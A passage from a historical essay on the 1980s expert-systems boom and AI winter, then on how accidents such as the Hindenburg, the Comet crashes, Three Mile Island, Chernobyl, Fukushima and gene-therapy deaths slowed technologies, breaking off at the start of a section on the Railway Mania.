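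In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott described how he built the system at Carnegie Mellon University. He started in December 1978 with a few days of lessons at DEC and two manuals, and by April he had a prototype of about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. DEC's experts then reviewed its mistakes on harder orders, and each mistake led to new or corrected rules. By September the system had about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that the special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

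XCON had 772 rules in June 1980, according to John McDermott's *R1* (1980), which uses the program's research name. Of these, 480 were about configuring computers and the rest were more general. Accounts of XCON often say that it started with 480 rules, which leaves out the general ones.

In the autumn of 1979 DEC gave XCON 50 recent orders, and six experts checked the results. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix and most of them in details that the human editors never worked out. DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980 and expected it to soon get at least 90% of orders right. But from May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Some reports came from confused users or faulty input. McDermott wrote that the problems fell about evenly into five classes. Three of these were errors in XCON's rules or component data, so the program was at fault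 in roughly a quarter of orders. The 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of the combinations customers could ask for.

XCON did get much better. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy, and puts the savings at $25 million a year. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year. DEC also sold computers for AI work, so it had a reason to advertise the larger figure. But even $25 million a year is a lot for a program whose first working version took less than one person-year to build.

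McDermott and DEC were also lucky in their choice of problem. They had nearly started with an older line of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components as the one they chose and vaguer constraints on how the components fitted together. McDermott thought that if they had started there, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

### Why more rules meant more work

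By December 1980 XCON had about 850 rules. *R1 And Beyond*, a mid-decade account by the DEC engineer Polit, gives 2,500, and by the late 1980s there were about 6,000. Existing rules also needed updating because DEC kept changing its products. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. For 6,000 rules, that is 2,400 to 3,000 changes a year, or around ten every working day.

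A change to one rule can affect others. Suppose the computer maker in the example above starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 will add an unnecessary second controller, and rule 3 may then add a cabinet to hold it. To prevent this, a maintainer has to add a condition to rule 1 and record whether each drive in the catalogue has its own controller. The maintainer could write a separate rule for the new drive instead. But when two of XCON's rules fitted, its engine ran the more specialised one, so a new rule could stop an old one from running in cases that its author hadn't thought about. McDermott limited the problem by grouping the rules by subtask. A maintainer still had to know which rules could come directly after a given rule, but on average there were only three.

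McDermott's team rewrote the program in 1980, reducing it to about 500 rules even though the new version did slightly more. The old one had become repetitive and convoluted because the team had added knowledge a piece at a time. The team had little choice but to work this way, since the experts often noticed omissions only when they saw the program get something wrong. For two subtasks, the experts had sworn that they had supplied all the relevant knowledge, but they were wrong. Many builders did not expect such gaps. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, writes that traditional approaches gave little thought to maintenance because people assumed that enough analysis at the start would produce a complete model.

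Expert systems were also brittle, meaning that they could fail badly on cases slightly outside what their rules covered. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain that programs that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for real applications. The practical ones relied on what experts had put into words and on ready-made tactics for solving problems, so they had nothing to fall back on when no rule applied. XCON at first laid cabinets out in a straight line, as if every computer room were indefinitely long, so it could not work out the length of some cables. A person who had once seen a computer room would not make that mistake, but fixing it in XCON took about 100 more rules.

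With the Cyc project, Doug Lenat tried to fix brittleness by giving a program everyday knowledge. He estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years to encode an encyclopedia's worth, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. According to Haigh, building a single consistent knowledge base may have proved impossible. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Lenat's original vision has not come true.

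By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, a figure that Haigh takes from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, an account by members of DEC's own team. Their cost was probably well below either estimate of the savings, since even at $100,000 per person per year, a generous assumption for the time, it would have been $5.9 million. But a company that used such a system less would have saved less without a matching fall in upkeep, which depends on how often the subject matter changes. With equally varied products and a tenth of DEC's orders, it would have saved $2.5–4 million and still faced much the same bill.

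Most expert systems were far smaller than XCON. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry observer's recollections, says that thousands of rules strained the software of the day and that few systems were that complex. So a typical customer's main difficulty was probably finding anyone who could maintain the rules.

### Japan, the United States and Britain

Government money made the boom bigger. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in the early 1980s, aimed to make AI a reality by about 1992, with computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Toosi and colleagues write that the Japanese government invested more than $1.3 billion in intelligent systems under a ten-year plan. They cite no source, and the figure is about three times the roughly $400 million usually given for the project itself, so it may include other programmes.

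In 1983, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book that presented the project as a threat to American industry and called for a national effort on the scale of the space shuttle. Feigenbaum was a serious scientist, but he had also co-founded companies that sold expert systems. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the companies of the period, Phillips (1999) writes that the book succeeded in directing funds to AI research, although the fear of Japanese superiority proved unfounded.

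The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of about $1 billion. DARPA promised Congress direct military applications and chose a self-driving land vehicle as one of the test cases. It also planned a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. This was an odd assumption ten years after Lighthill had argued that faster computers would not be enough, although the shift from general search to specialist knowledge gave DARPA some reason to think things had changed.

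Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983, with a budget usually given as £350 million from government and industry. It covered expert systems, chip design, software engineering and speech technology. The programme ended the decade of lost confidence in British AI that followed the Lighthill report.

The Americans and the British both justified their programmes partly by pointing to Japan's, so three governments committing money at about the same time was weaker evidence for the technology than three independent decisions would have been.

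### The "Dark Ages of AI" panel

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its 1984 meeting in Austin, Texas. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) describes John McCarthy at a terminal in the exhibition hall, where Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were demonstrating their products. The programme also included a panel on whether the AI boom would end badly, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

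Drew McDermott of Yale (not XCON's John McDermott, who was also on the panel) opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its vehicles fail to roll. The Fifth Generation comes to nothing, and Japan's government immediately leaves computing. Every start-up fails, big companies lose interest, nobody can get money for AI, and researchers rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter". But he added, "I don't think this scenario is very likely to happen", and he thought even a milder version unlikely.

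Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier and explained why. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people, so many of the recruits had only read a book about AI. He expected their projects to disappoint and the companies' presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, above the people at DARPA who understood the research. Schank also thought the rush to build products was drawing people away from the hard scientific problems, and he admitted that he had failed to do in ten years what he had once expected to.

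John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He argued that customers who had expected too much would learn what the technology could do, and would keep paying as long as a reasonable share of projects worked. When someone in the audience asked for examples besides XCON, he listed several systems but could not say how much money most of them saved. A man from a very large company said that his group of four had modest aims and was already trying to drop the terms "AI" and "expert systems".

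Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the makers of AI machines and software, but thought the government would keep up its funding. An audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut off speech research in the 1970s. Ohlander saw no chance of a repeat, partly because the head of DARPA had enthusiastically endorsed Strategic Computing, though that endorsement would help only while that person was in charge. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University hoped for an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.

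### Lisp machines and ordinary workstations

Ohlander's shake-out hit hardware first. Most American AI researchers wrote in Lisp, a programming language that stores everything as linked lists. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues explain in *Symbolics, Inc* why Lisp ran badly on the shared computers of the 1970s. Each link in a list needs two memory addresses. On the PDP-10, the usual machine in AI laboratories, an address had only 18 bits, so a program could refer to at most 262,144 (2¹⁸) places in memory. Large expert systems needed more. The machine also split its time among many users, and its instructions did not suit Lisp. A short program for calculating factorials took 576 bits on the PDP-10, compared with 160 on a machine that MIT had designed for Lisp.

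Two companies grew out of MIT to sell such "Lisp machines", and Symbolics was the larger. Its computers were better for the purpose, and for a few years buyers had few alternatives. But general-purpose workstations were getting much cheaper. Tech Insider's *Information Processing*, a reprint of a 1986 magazine article, reports that the price of a workstation had fallen from $40,000 in 1981 to $10,000. A high-end Lisp machine still cost about $50,000 in 1988. Makers of ordinary workstations could spread the cost of a new chip over far more customers, so specialised machines had to improve very fast to stay ahead.

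Software companies noticed. Tech Monitor reported that Carnegie Group and others were rewriting their tools in C, a more common language, so that they would run on ordinary machines. Their customers then no longer needed a Lisp machine. Symbolics laid off 160 people, 17% of its staff. Its revenue, from the figures in Graylin and colleagues, went like this:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
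|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product sales fell by 45% in two years while income from training and consulting doubled. Demand for new machines collapsed, but existing owners evidently still wanted help with theirs.

Graylin and colleagues put most of the blame on management. Symbolics designed its own chips, circuit boards, operating system and email program, and its leaders disagreed about what sort of company it was. In January 1988 the board forced out both the chief executive and the chief operating officer, who had been fighting over strategy. Better managers might have moved the software to other companies' computers sooner, but it is harder to see how they could have saved the hardware. Withington (1991), a Symbolics employee,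 mentions in a draft titled *The Lisp Machine* that many Lisp machine makers had failed, and points to the progress of ordinary processors and the shift to standard equipment.

This was a crash in the market for one kind of computer. Falling hardware prices should have helped companies that used expert systems, because they could now run the same programs on much cheaper machines.

### Customers and DARPA

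But many of those companies could not keep their systems going. Even DEC found it hard. It had been the main supplier of computers to AI laboratories and had Carnegie Mellon's help, but its maintenance group still took about a year to take over XCON. DEC eventually gave new staff a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. An insurance company that bought a shell for its underwriters had none of DEC's advantages, and the boom had raised the wages of anyone who could help. Haigh observes that customers who had bought software to automate expertise then had to hire new experts to maintain it.

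Phillips lists other mistakes by the sellers. Many sold tools to people who didn't know how to use them and wanted a finished solution to a business problem. The products often could not exchange data with customers' existing systems, and several companies missed the spread of personal computers in offices. This evidence fits Schank's prediction about half-trained groups well.

DARPA's retreat had separate causes. Some Strategic Computing projects disappointed, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts put pressure on the rest. At the end of 1987 the agency gave up on the autonomous land vehicle. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office that year, wanted to support only the most promising technologies and did not think AI was one of them. He cut AI research deeply, and DARPA moved towards supercomputers for numerical work. Ohlander was wrong about AI in general, although speech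 recognition, the subject of the exchange in Austin, did well under the programme, as he had expected.

Symbolics' product sales were already falling in fiscal 1987, and attendance at AI conferences had peaked in 1986, both before DARPA abandoned the vehicle. The government therefore did not start the decline, though it surely deepened it. It is less clear how much funding AI research lost, because the $1 billion total for Strategic Computing also paid for chips and computer designs. Measuring the cut would require figures for DARPA's yearly spending on AI alone.

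Company failures are also difficult to count, and neither Toosi and colleagues nor Haigh gives a number. Toosi and colleagues write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by the late 1980s, with hundreds of companies, but their total includes robots and vision systems. The well-known expert-system companies were small. IntelliCorp, for example, took in about $5 million in the last quarter of 1987 and lost $972,000.

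### The worst case compared with events

The comparison below suggests that Haigh overstates the case when he writes that by the end of the decade the catastrophe was happening just as Drew McDermott had described.

| Worst case in 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as vehicles fail to roll | Partly true. DARPA dropped the vehicle and cut AI, but the vehicle project had met some of its navigation goals |
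| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan leaves computing at once | Half true. The project missed its main goals, but Japan saw it through and began another computing programme in 1992 |
| Every start-up fails | False. Symbolics went bankrupt in the end, but it was still operating in 1991 |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | False by 1989. Texas Instruments launched a cheaper Lisp machine in March 1988, and DEC was still expanding XCON's successor systems |
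| Nobody can get money for AI | Exaggerated. DARPA's cuts were deep, but speech research continued |
| Researchers rename their projects | Largely true, and it had begun by the time of the panel |

The real winter was milder and slower than Drew McDermott's scenario, and printed references to AI were still falling in 2010. Still, he named most of the things that would go wrong, and was mistaken mainly in thinking that even a milder version was unlikely. Many of the people best placed to judge were at that discussion, and they disagreed on the fairly simple question of whether disappointed customers would lower their expectations or leave. John McDermott's view was reasonable for a company like DEC, whose system paid for itself, but most customers had nothing comparable to lose by leaving.

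### Why databases succeeded

Relational databases began in much the same way as expert systems, at about the same time. A relational database stores information in tables, such as one of customers and one of orders, and a user can ask for "all orders from customers in Ohio" without specifying how the computer should search. When researchers proposed this around 1970, many people doubted it could be fast enough to be practical. IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, then built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities turned the idea into products. Pioneers of both technologies won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Oracle, one of the database companies, is now among the most successful businesses in the world.

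Haigh attributes the difference to the skills that customers needed. Both kinds of company sold a general engine that the buyer had to fill, with records for a database or rules for an expert system. A clerk can add the ten-thousandth customer to a database the same way as the first, and the new row does not change what the other rows mean. Each rule in an expert system can alter the effect of the others, and the buyer needs a specialist to write them. Databases need specialists too, but mainly to design the tables and keep the system running. A database became more useful as the company used it more, at little extra cost per record.

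This explanation suggests that organising the rules better might have helped, and there is some evidence that it did. Wright and colleagues describe PROSE, a program that AT&T used in the early 1990s to configure telephone equipment, some of which changed nearly as fast as DEC's products. PROSE kept product knowledge in a form that the computer could check for contradictions and that product experts could read with a little help. Manually prepared specifications had taken seven to fourteen days to reach the factory, while PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button. This is a single case reported by PROSE's own developers, but it suggests that the first generation's maintenance costs came partly from its methods and could be reduced.

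### Where AI kept growing

AI also kept its place in teaching. In the United States, a task force on the computer science curriculum named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas in 1988, and the detailed curriculum of 1991 required all students to cover it, though for only nine lecture hours. Universities were making AI a standard subject just as the industry was shrinking. But curricula change slowly, so these may reflect enthusiasm from a few years earlier.

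The rise in South Korean publications and funding in the same years is harder to explain as a delay. Korean researchers had access to much the same methods, so if the methods alone had caused the winter, South Korea should have had one too. Its growth suggests that the winter had American causes, such as DARPA's change of priorities and the failure of companies like Symbolics, although Korea was probably also starting from a low base. Haigh expects historians will have to reassess the period once they stop treating AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project.

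## Accidents that stopped or slowed other technologies, 1937 to 2011

AI lost its funders and customers after disappointing them, but an accident can stop a technology while people are still enthusiastic about it. Passenger airships never recovered from the Hindenburg fire, while jet airliners were back in service a few years after two Comets broke up in the air. Nuclear power and gene therapy had more mixed histories. In all four cases some of the trouble had begun before the accident, so it is easy to overstate the accident's effect.

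### The Hindenburg

A German company started the world's first airline in 1910 using zeppelins, airships with a rigid frame around bags of hydrogen. By mid-1914 it had carried more than 10,000 paying passengers. In 1936 the zeppelin Hindenburg began crossing the North Atlantic in two to three days, about twice as fast as the best ocean liners, when no airline flew passengers over that route by aeroplane.

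On 6 May 1937 the airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey, on its 63rd flight, and burned up in about half a minute. The fire killed 35 of the 97 people on board and one man on the ground. Investigators never established what started it. The usual explanation is that static electricity ignited leaking hydrogen.

The danger of hydrogen was well known. In 1913 an engine had sucked in hydrogen vented from a German naval airship, and the explosion killed all 28 people on board. The zeppelin airlines relied on careful handling, and they had never lost a paying passenger before 1937. The Hindenburg's designers originally wanted helium, which doesn't burn, but the United States controlled nearly all of the world's supply and banned its export. Congress relaxed the ban after the fire, but the US interior secretary refused to release the helium to Germany after it annexed Austria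 in March 1938. The Hindenburg's sister ship flew 30 times on hydrogen, without commercial passengers, and its owners scrapped it in 1940.

Helium would not have made airships safe. The US Navy had filled the Akron and the Macon with it and lost both in bad weather, in 1933 and 1935. Britain had given up on airships after a crash in 1930 killed 48 people. The economics were also poor. On its last flight the Hindenburg carried 61 crew for 36 passengers, although about a third of the crew were trainees. In June 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in flying boats that cruised more than twice as fast. The war that began in September would have closed the German service anyway, so the fire probably ended passenger airships only a couple of years early.

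### The Comet

The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in May 1952, less than thirteen years after the first flight of any jet aircraft. The Comet was roughly 50% faster than the propeller airliners of the day.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The British airline BOAC grounded its Comets and made dozens of modifications to address every cause its engineers could think of. It resumed flights on 23 March without knowing what had caused the crash. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

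The government's aircraft laboratory at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin and let it out. Each cycle stretched the metal about as much as a real flight, when the air in the cabin is at a much higher pressure than the air outside. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including the aircraft's 1,221 real ones. A crack had started at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall, where stress is concentrated, and had grown a little with each cycle, a process called metal fatigue. The two lost aircraft had made about 1,290 and 900 flights.

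A section of the Comet's cabin had survived some 16,000 cycles in De Havilland's fatigue test. But engineers had previously used the same section for a strength test, at up to twice the normal pressure. The overload permanently stretched the metal at the corners. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed those corners, so later cycles pulled on them less than they would have in a new aircraft. The fatigue test therefore overstated the Comet's life more than tenfold.

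A redesigned Comet with a thicker skin started the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958, four and a half years after the second crash. Boeing's 707, which could carry far more passengers, entered service three weeks later. Boeing built about a thousand 707s, while De Havilland built 114 Comets, including prototypes. Jet travel as a whole was interrupted for less time than the Comet was, because the Soviet airline Aeroflot introduced a jet airliner in 1956.

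Boeing began work on the 707's prototype in 1952, before the Comet crashes, and flew it three months after the one near Naples. Since the original Comet had only about 40 seats, a bigger competitor would probably have overtaken it eventually. Because of the accidents, de Havilland lost the years when it would have had the market almost to itself.

### Reactor orders before and after Three Mile Island

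Nuclear power grew quickly in the 1960s and early 1970s. The United States had 13 operable reactors at the end of 1968 and 70 at the end of 1978. New orders followed a different pattern, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | New US orders | Orders cancelled | Construction permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
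| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

US orders for nuclear plants fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, describes several causes. Demand for large power plants that run around the clock had grown by 6–7% a year in the 1960s, but began to shrink after the 1973 oil crisis. Inflation and interest rates rose, which is especially hard on plants that cost a great deal before they earn anything. Federal and state regulators conducted separate reviews, and some projects cost ten times their budgets.

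The accident began on 28 March 1979, when a pump stopped and cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, about 6% of full power at first and still about 1% a day later. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left a valve closed, so no water got through for eight minutes. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but stuck open. The control panel did not show this, so the operators didn't realise that they were losing cooling water. They switched off a pump that was supplying more, and about half of the core melted.

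The heavy steel vessel around the core held. People living within 16 km received about as much radiation as they get from natural sources in two weeks. The same kind of valve had failed in the same way at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. Engineers there had asked for similar plants to be warned, but the request got lost in the bureaucracy.

No US utility ordered a reactor between 1979 and 2003. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island can't have caused the collapse in orders, because it was already under way. Utilities had ordered only 13 reactors in the four years before the accident and had cancelled 37. They cancelled 48 in the next four years, an increase of less than a third. The accident may well have prevented a recovery in orders, though, as it brought stricter rules and more local opposition, both of which made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to complete.

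Meanwhile, the number of operable US reactors kept rising, to a peak of 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered long before. The slump therefore didn't show up in the number of working reactors until about fifteen years after it began.

### Chernobyl

In most Western reactors, water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, and the nuclear reaction needs slow neutrons to continue. If the water boils away, the reaction dies down. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, graphite slowed the neutrons, and the cooling water absorbed some of them. As the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and the power rose.

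On the night of 25–26 April 1986 the operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps for the 30 to 50 seconds the diesel generators needed to start. The reactor had been running at half power for much of the day, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in it. The reactor's output dropped almost to nothing. The operators should have shut it down, but instead they pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise the power. During the test the water started to boil and the power surged. They pressed the emergency button, but the rods went in slowly, and graphite sections at their ends briefly strengthened the reaction. Explosions threw fuel out of the building. The reactor had no proper containment structure, partly because one would have doubled the cost.

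Soviet engineers had known about the flaw in the rods since 1983 and had not corrected it. After the accident they added neutron absorbers to the other reactors of this type, sped up the shutdown system and banned continuous running at low power.

Public opinion quickly turned against nuclear power. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites a Finnish survey in which favourable views of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% and unfavourable ones rose from 32% to 44%. After a referendum in 1987, Italy closed all four of its nuclear plants.

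### Measuring the effect of accidents on building

How much less did the world build because of these accidents? Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, used yearly data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. The study covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a 1969 accident at Lucens, a small Swiss reactor. The working paper gives the main equation, which in simplified form is:

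log S = a + b₁ log S′ + b₂ log E′ + c₁L + c₂T + c₃C

S is the capacity, in megawatts, of the reactors a country started building that year, and S′ is the same figure for the previous year. E′ is the country's energy use in the previous year, and *a* is a constant that differs by country. L, T and C equal 1 in the years when the accidents at Lucens, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, respectively, were affecting that country, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the estimated sizes of these effects.

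Because nobody knows in advance how many years an accident's influence lasts, Csereklyei tried every combination of durations for each country, 30,504 in all, and kept the one that fitted best. The estimates were 0.34 for Lucens, −0.02 for Three Mile Island and −0.82 for Chernobyl. Only Chernobyl's was clearly negative, and it shrank to −0.54 in a version that allowed for a steady downward trend in building. In the separate estimates for each country, Three Mile Island had its largest negative effect in the United States, where it lasted to the end of the data. Its effect was also clearly negative in some other countries, including Germany (until 1985) and Finland (until 2004), but positive in others, such as France and Sweden. Chernobyl's effect ended in 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea.

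A change of −0.82 in a natural logarithm is a fall of about 56%, since e^−0.82 is 0.44. The working paper wrongly interprets it to mean that, without Chernobyl, countries would have started 82% more capacity. Even the 56% is unreliable, because at least half of the country-years had no reactor starts. Zero has no logarithm, so the model adds one megawatt to every figure, and going from nothing to a 1,000-megawatt reactor then raises log S by 6.9. The −0.82 could therefore mean that a country's chance of starting such a reactor in a given year fell by 12 percentage points.

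A bigger problem is that choosing the durations that fit best and then testing the effect on the same data makes chance patterns look like real effects. One result was that Lucens held back Chinese reactor building until 2004, which Csereklyei herself considers unlikely. In several countries the Chernobyl period runs to 2009, so the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that discouraged building after 1986, such as competition from gas plants or, in France, the fact that nuclear power already supplied most of the electricity. The American result has a similar weakness. Construction usually starts some years after an order, so the collapse in orders in 1974–75 would have reduced construction starts around 1979 even without an accident.

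Makarin and colleagues studied 34 countries and found that, after Chernobyl, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer operating reactors a year than before, with a larger drop in democracies. But they counted working reactors, which start operating a decade or more after they are ordered. US regulators issued no construction permits after 1979, so growth there would have ended around 1990 even without Chernobyl.

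Their evidence about politics is more useful. After Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, a pattern that was absent before the accident. British MPs sponsored by miners' unions also became more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other safety issues. The accident evidently gave nuclear power's competitors an argument they could use for years.

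Taken together, the studies show that Chernobyl probably reduced reactor building in much of the world, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Fukushima and reactor building since

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The reactors shut down and the diesel generators started. About an hour later a tsunami some 14 metres high overtopped defences designed for 5.7 metres and destroyed the generators. Without cooling, three reactors melted down, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded. Japanese engineers had worried during construction that the generators were too low, but the owner kept to the American supplier's plans.

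Germany had extended the lives of its reactors the year before, but it now closed the oldest ones at once and shut the last in 2023. Japan gradually stopped all of its reactors and ran none between September 2013 and August 2015. Green (2026) reports in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* that 18 were still in long-term outage in July 2026. Green is an anti-nuclear campaigner, but the figures come from an annual survey of the industry.

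Whether nuclear power has recovered depends on where one looks. The world's reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). Outside China, though, output was 14% below its 2006 level, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity had fallen from 17.5% in 1996 to 8.8%. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts ten construction starts in 2025, nine of them in China and one in Russia. (The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* counts a second Russian one.)

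Cost probably explains much of this difference. Makarin and colleagues report that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. The estimated cost of two reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and they were connected to the grid only in 2023 and 2024. Strict regulation after the accidents contributed to high Western costs, but costs were already climbing before 1979. Western reactor building would probably have slowed sharply even without an accident, though perhaps not for so long.

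### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually with an altered virus, called a vector, that carries the gene. The first trial began in 1990 with a four-year-old girl who had an inherited immune deficiency. It caused great excitement, but results came slowly. The girl still needed her usual medicine, and by 1999 no country had approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease.

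Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him the highest of six tested doses of a gene therapy vector made from an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed and he died four days later. Another patient had survived the same dose, as *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects* notes, so researchers could not have predicted his death from the dose alone.

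Two monkeys had already died of similar liver damage in the preclinical work, according to the review *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had failed to report important safety information, had not properly informed patients of the risks and had enrolled ineligible people. *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* adds that critics pointed to the researchers' financial interest in a good result. In January 2000 the FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials.

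The treatment wasn't working well, either. It had restored the missing enzyme to 80–90% of normal activity in mice, but the vector reached only about 1% of liver cells in patients, as *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* reports. Researchers would have had to rethink this approach even if Gelsinger had lived.

The next setback came from a treatment for X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1), which leaves children almost without an immune system from birth. Doctors in France took blood stem cells from eleven children with the disease, added the missing gene with a retrovirus and returned the cells. Nine improved dramatically, but four of those nine later developed leukaemia. One patient in a British trial also developed it, making five cases among the 20 patients in the two trials. One of the five died.

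A retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's own DNA, and the researchers could not choose where. The vector also carried a genetic switch to keep the new gene active. In most of the leukaemia cases, the vector had landed near a gene called *LMO2*, which can make cells multiply, and the switch had turned that gene on as well. Each child received a great many altered cells, with insertions in different places, so a dangerous insertion could be very rare per cell and still be likely in a patient.

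According to *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2*, scientists had widely discussed this risk, but nobody had seen a case before these trials. *A Look to Future Directions in Gene Therapy Research for Monogenic Diseases* attributes this to animal studies that were not robust or quantitative enough to detect the risk. The leukaemias were also hard to detect because they took at least two years to appear.

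In January 2003 the FDA halted all trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that the agency eased the ban in April, after its advisers discussed how trials for life-threatening diseases could continue with safeguards. Untreated SCID-X1 usually kills in infancy, and many patients have no well-matched bone marrow donor, so stopping the trials also endangered children.

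Researchers removed the powerful switch from later vectors and turned to other viruses. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and in 2017 the United States approved one for an inherited form of blindness. The field took 13 to 18 years to recover from Gelsinger's death, far longer than any official halt. The cancer risk remains. By 2024, seven of 67 children in trials of a newer gene therapy for a brain disease had developed blood cancers.

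### What separated a pause from an end

Finding the cause of an accident helped a technology recover, but it was not enough. Engineers understood Chernobyl about as well as they understood the Comet crashes, and most Western reactors never had Chernobyl's flaw, yet Western countries built few reactors afterwards. Nobody has ever proved what ignited the Hindenburg, but using helium instead of hydrogen would have removed the fuel for the fire whatever the spark was. The United States had the helium and wouldn't sell it to Germany.

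The alternatives seem to have mattered more. An airline that gave up on jets in 1954 had to go back to slower aeroplanes, and a child with SCID-X1 might have no other treatment. Airship passengers, by contrast, were about to get a faster way across the Atlantic. A power company that decided against a reactor could build a gas plant in about two years, and its customers would notice no difference.

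How long a developer needs public and official support also matters. De Havilland could find the fault, redesign the aircraft and get it certified within a few years. A reactor can take more than a decade to plan and build, and regulators may add requirements after construction has started. Investors therefore have to worry about an accident anywhere in the world during that time, and about the next few elections. Chinese state-owned companies with firm government backing have less to fear from either, which may be why Chernobyl's estimated effect in China ended so early.

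These four cases are famous partly because of their large consequences, so they can't show how often an accident ends a technology. A fairer sample would include many accidents that caused only short interruptions, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, after which flights resumed in less than three years.

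## Investment crashes and physical limits in other technologies, 1845 to 2005

A technology can lose its investors or stop improving without any accident. British railway shares fell by almost two thirds between 1845 and 1849, and American technology shares fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002, yet railway and internet traffic kept growing. Airliners and computer processors ran into physical limits instead. Airliners still fly no faster than they did around 1960, but chip designers found another way to raise performance.

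### The Railway Mania

In 1843 Britain had 2,044 miles of railway, ten times as many as in 1833, and the lines already linked most of the big cities. The president of the Institution of Civil Engineers had recently advised young engineers not to depend on finding work at home. Then two good harvests and low interest rates gave people money to invest, and towns without a railway badly wanted one. A company needed Parliament's approval to make landowners sell, and the mileage Parliament approved rose from 91 in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. These figures come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a history of the Railway Mania by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko.

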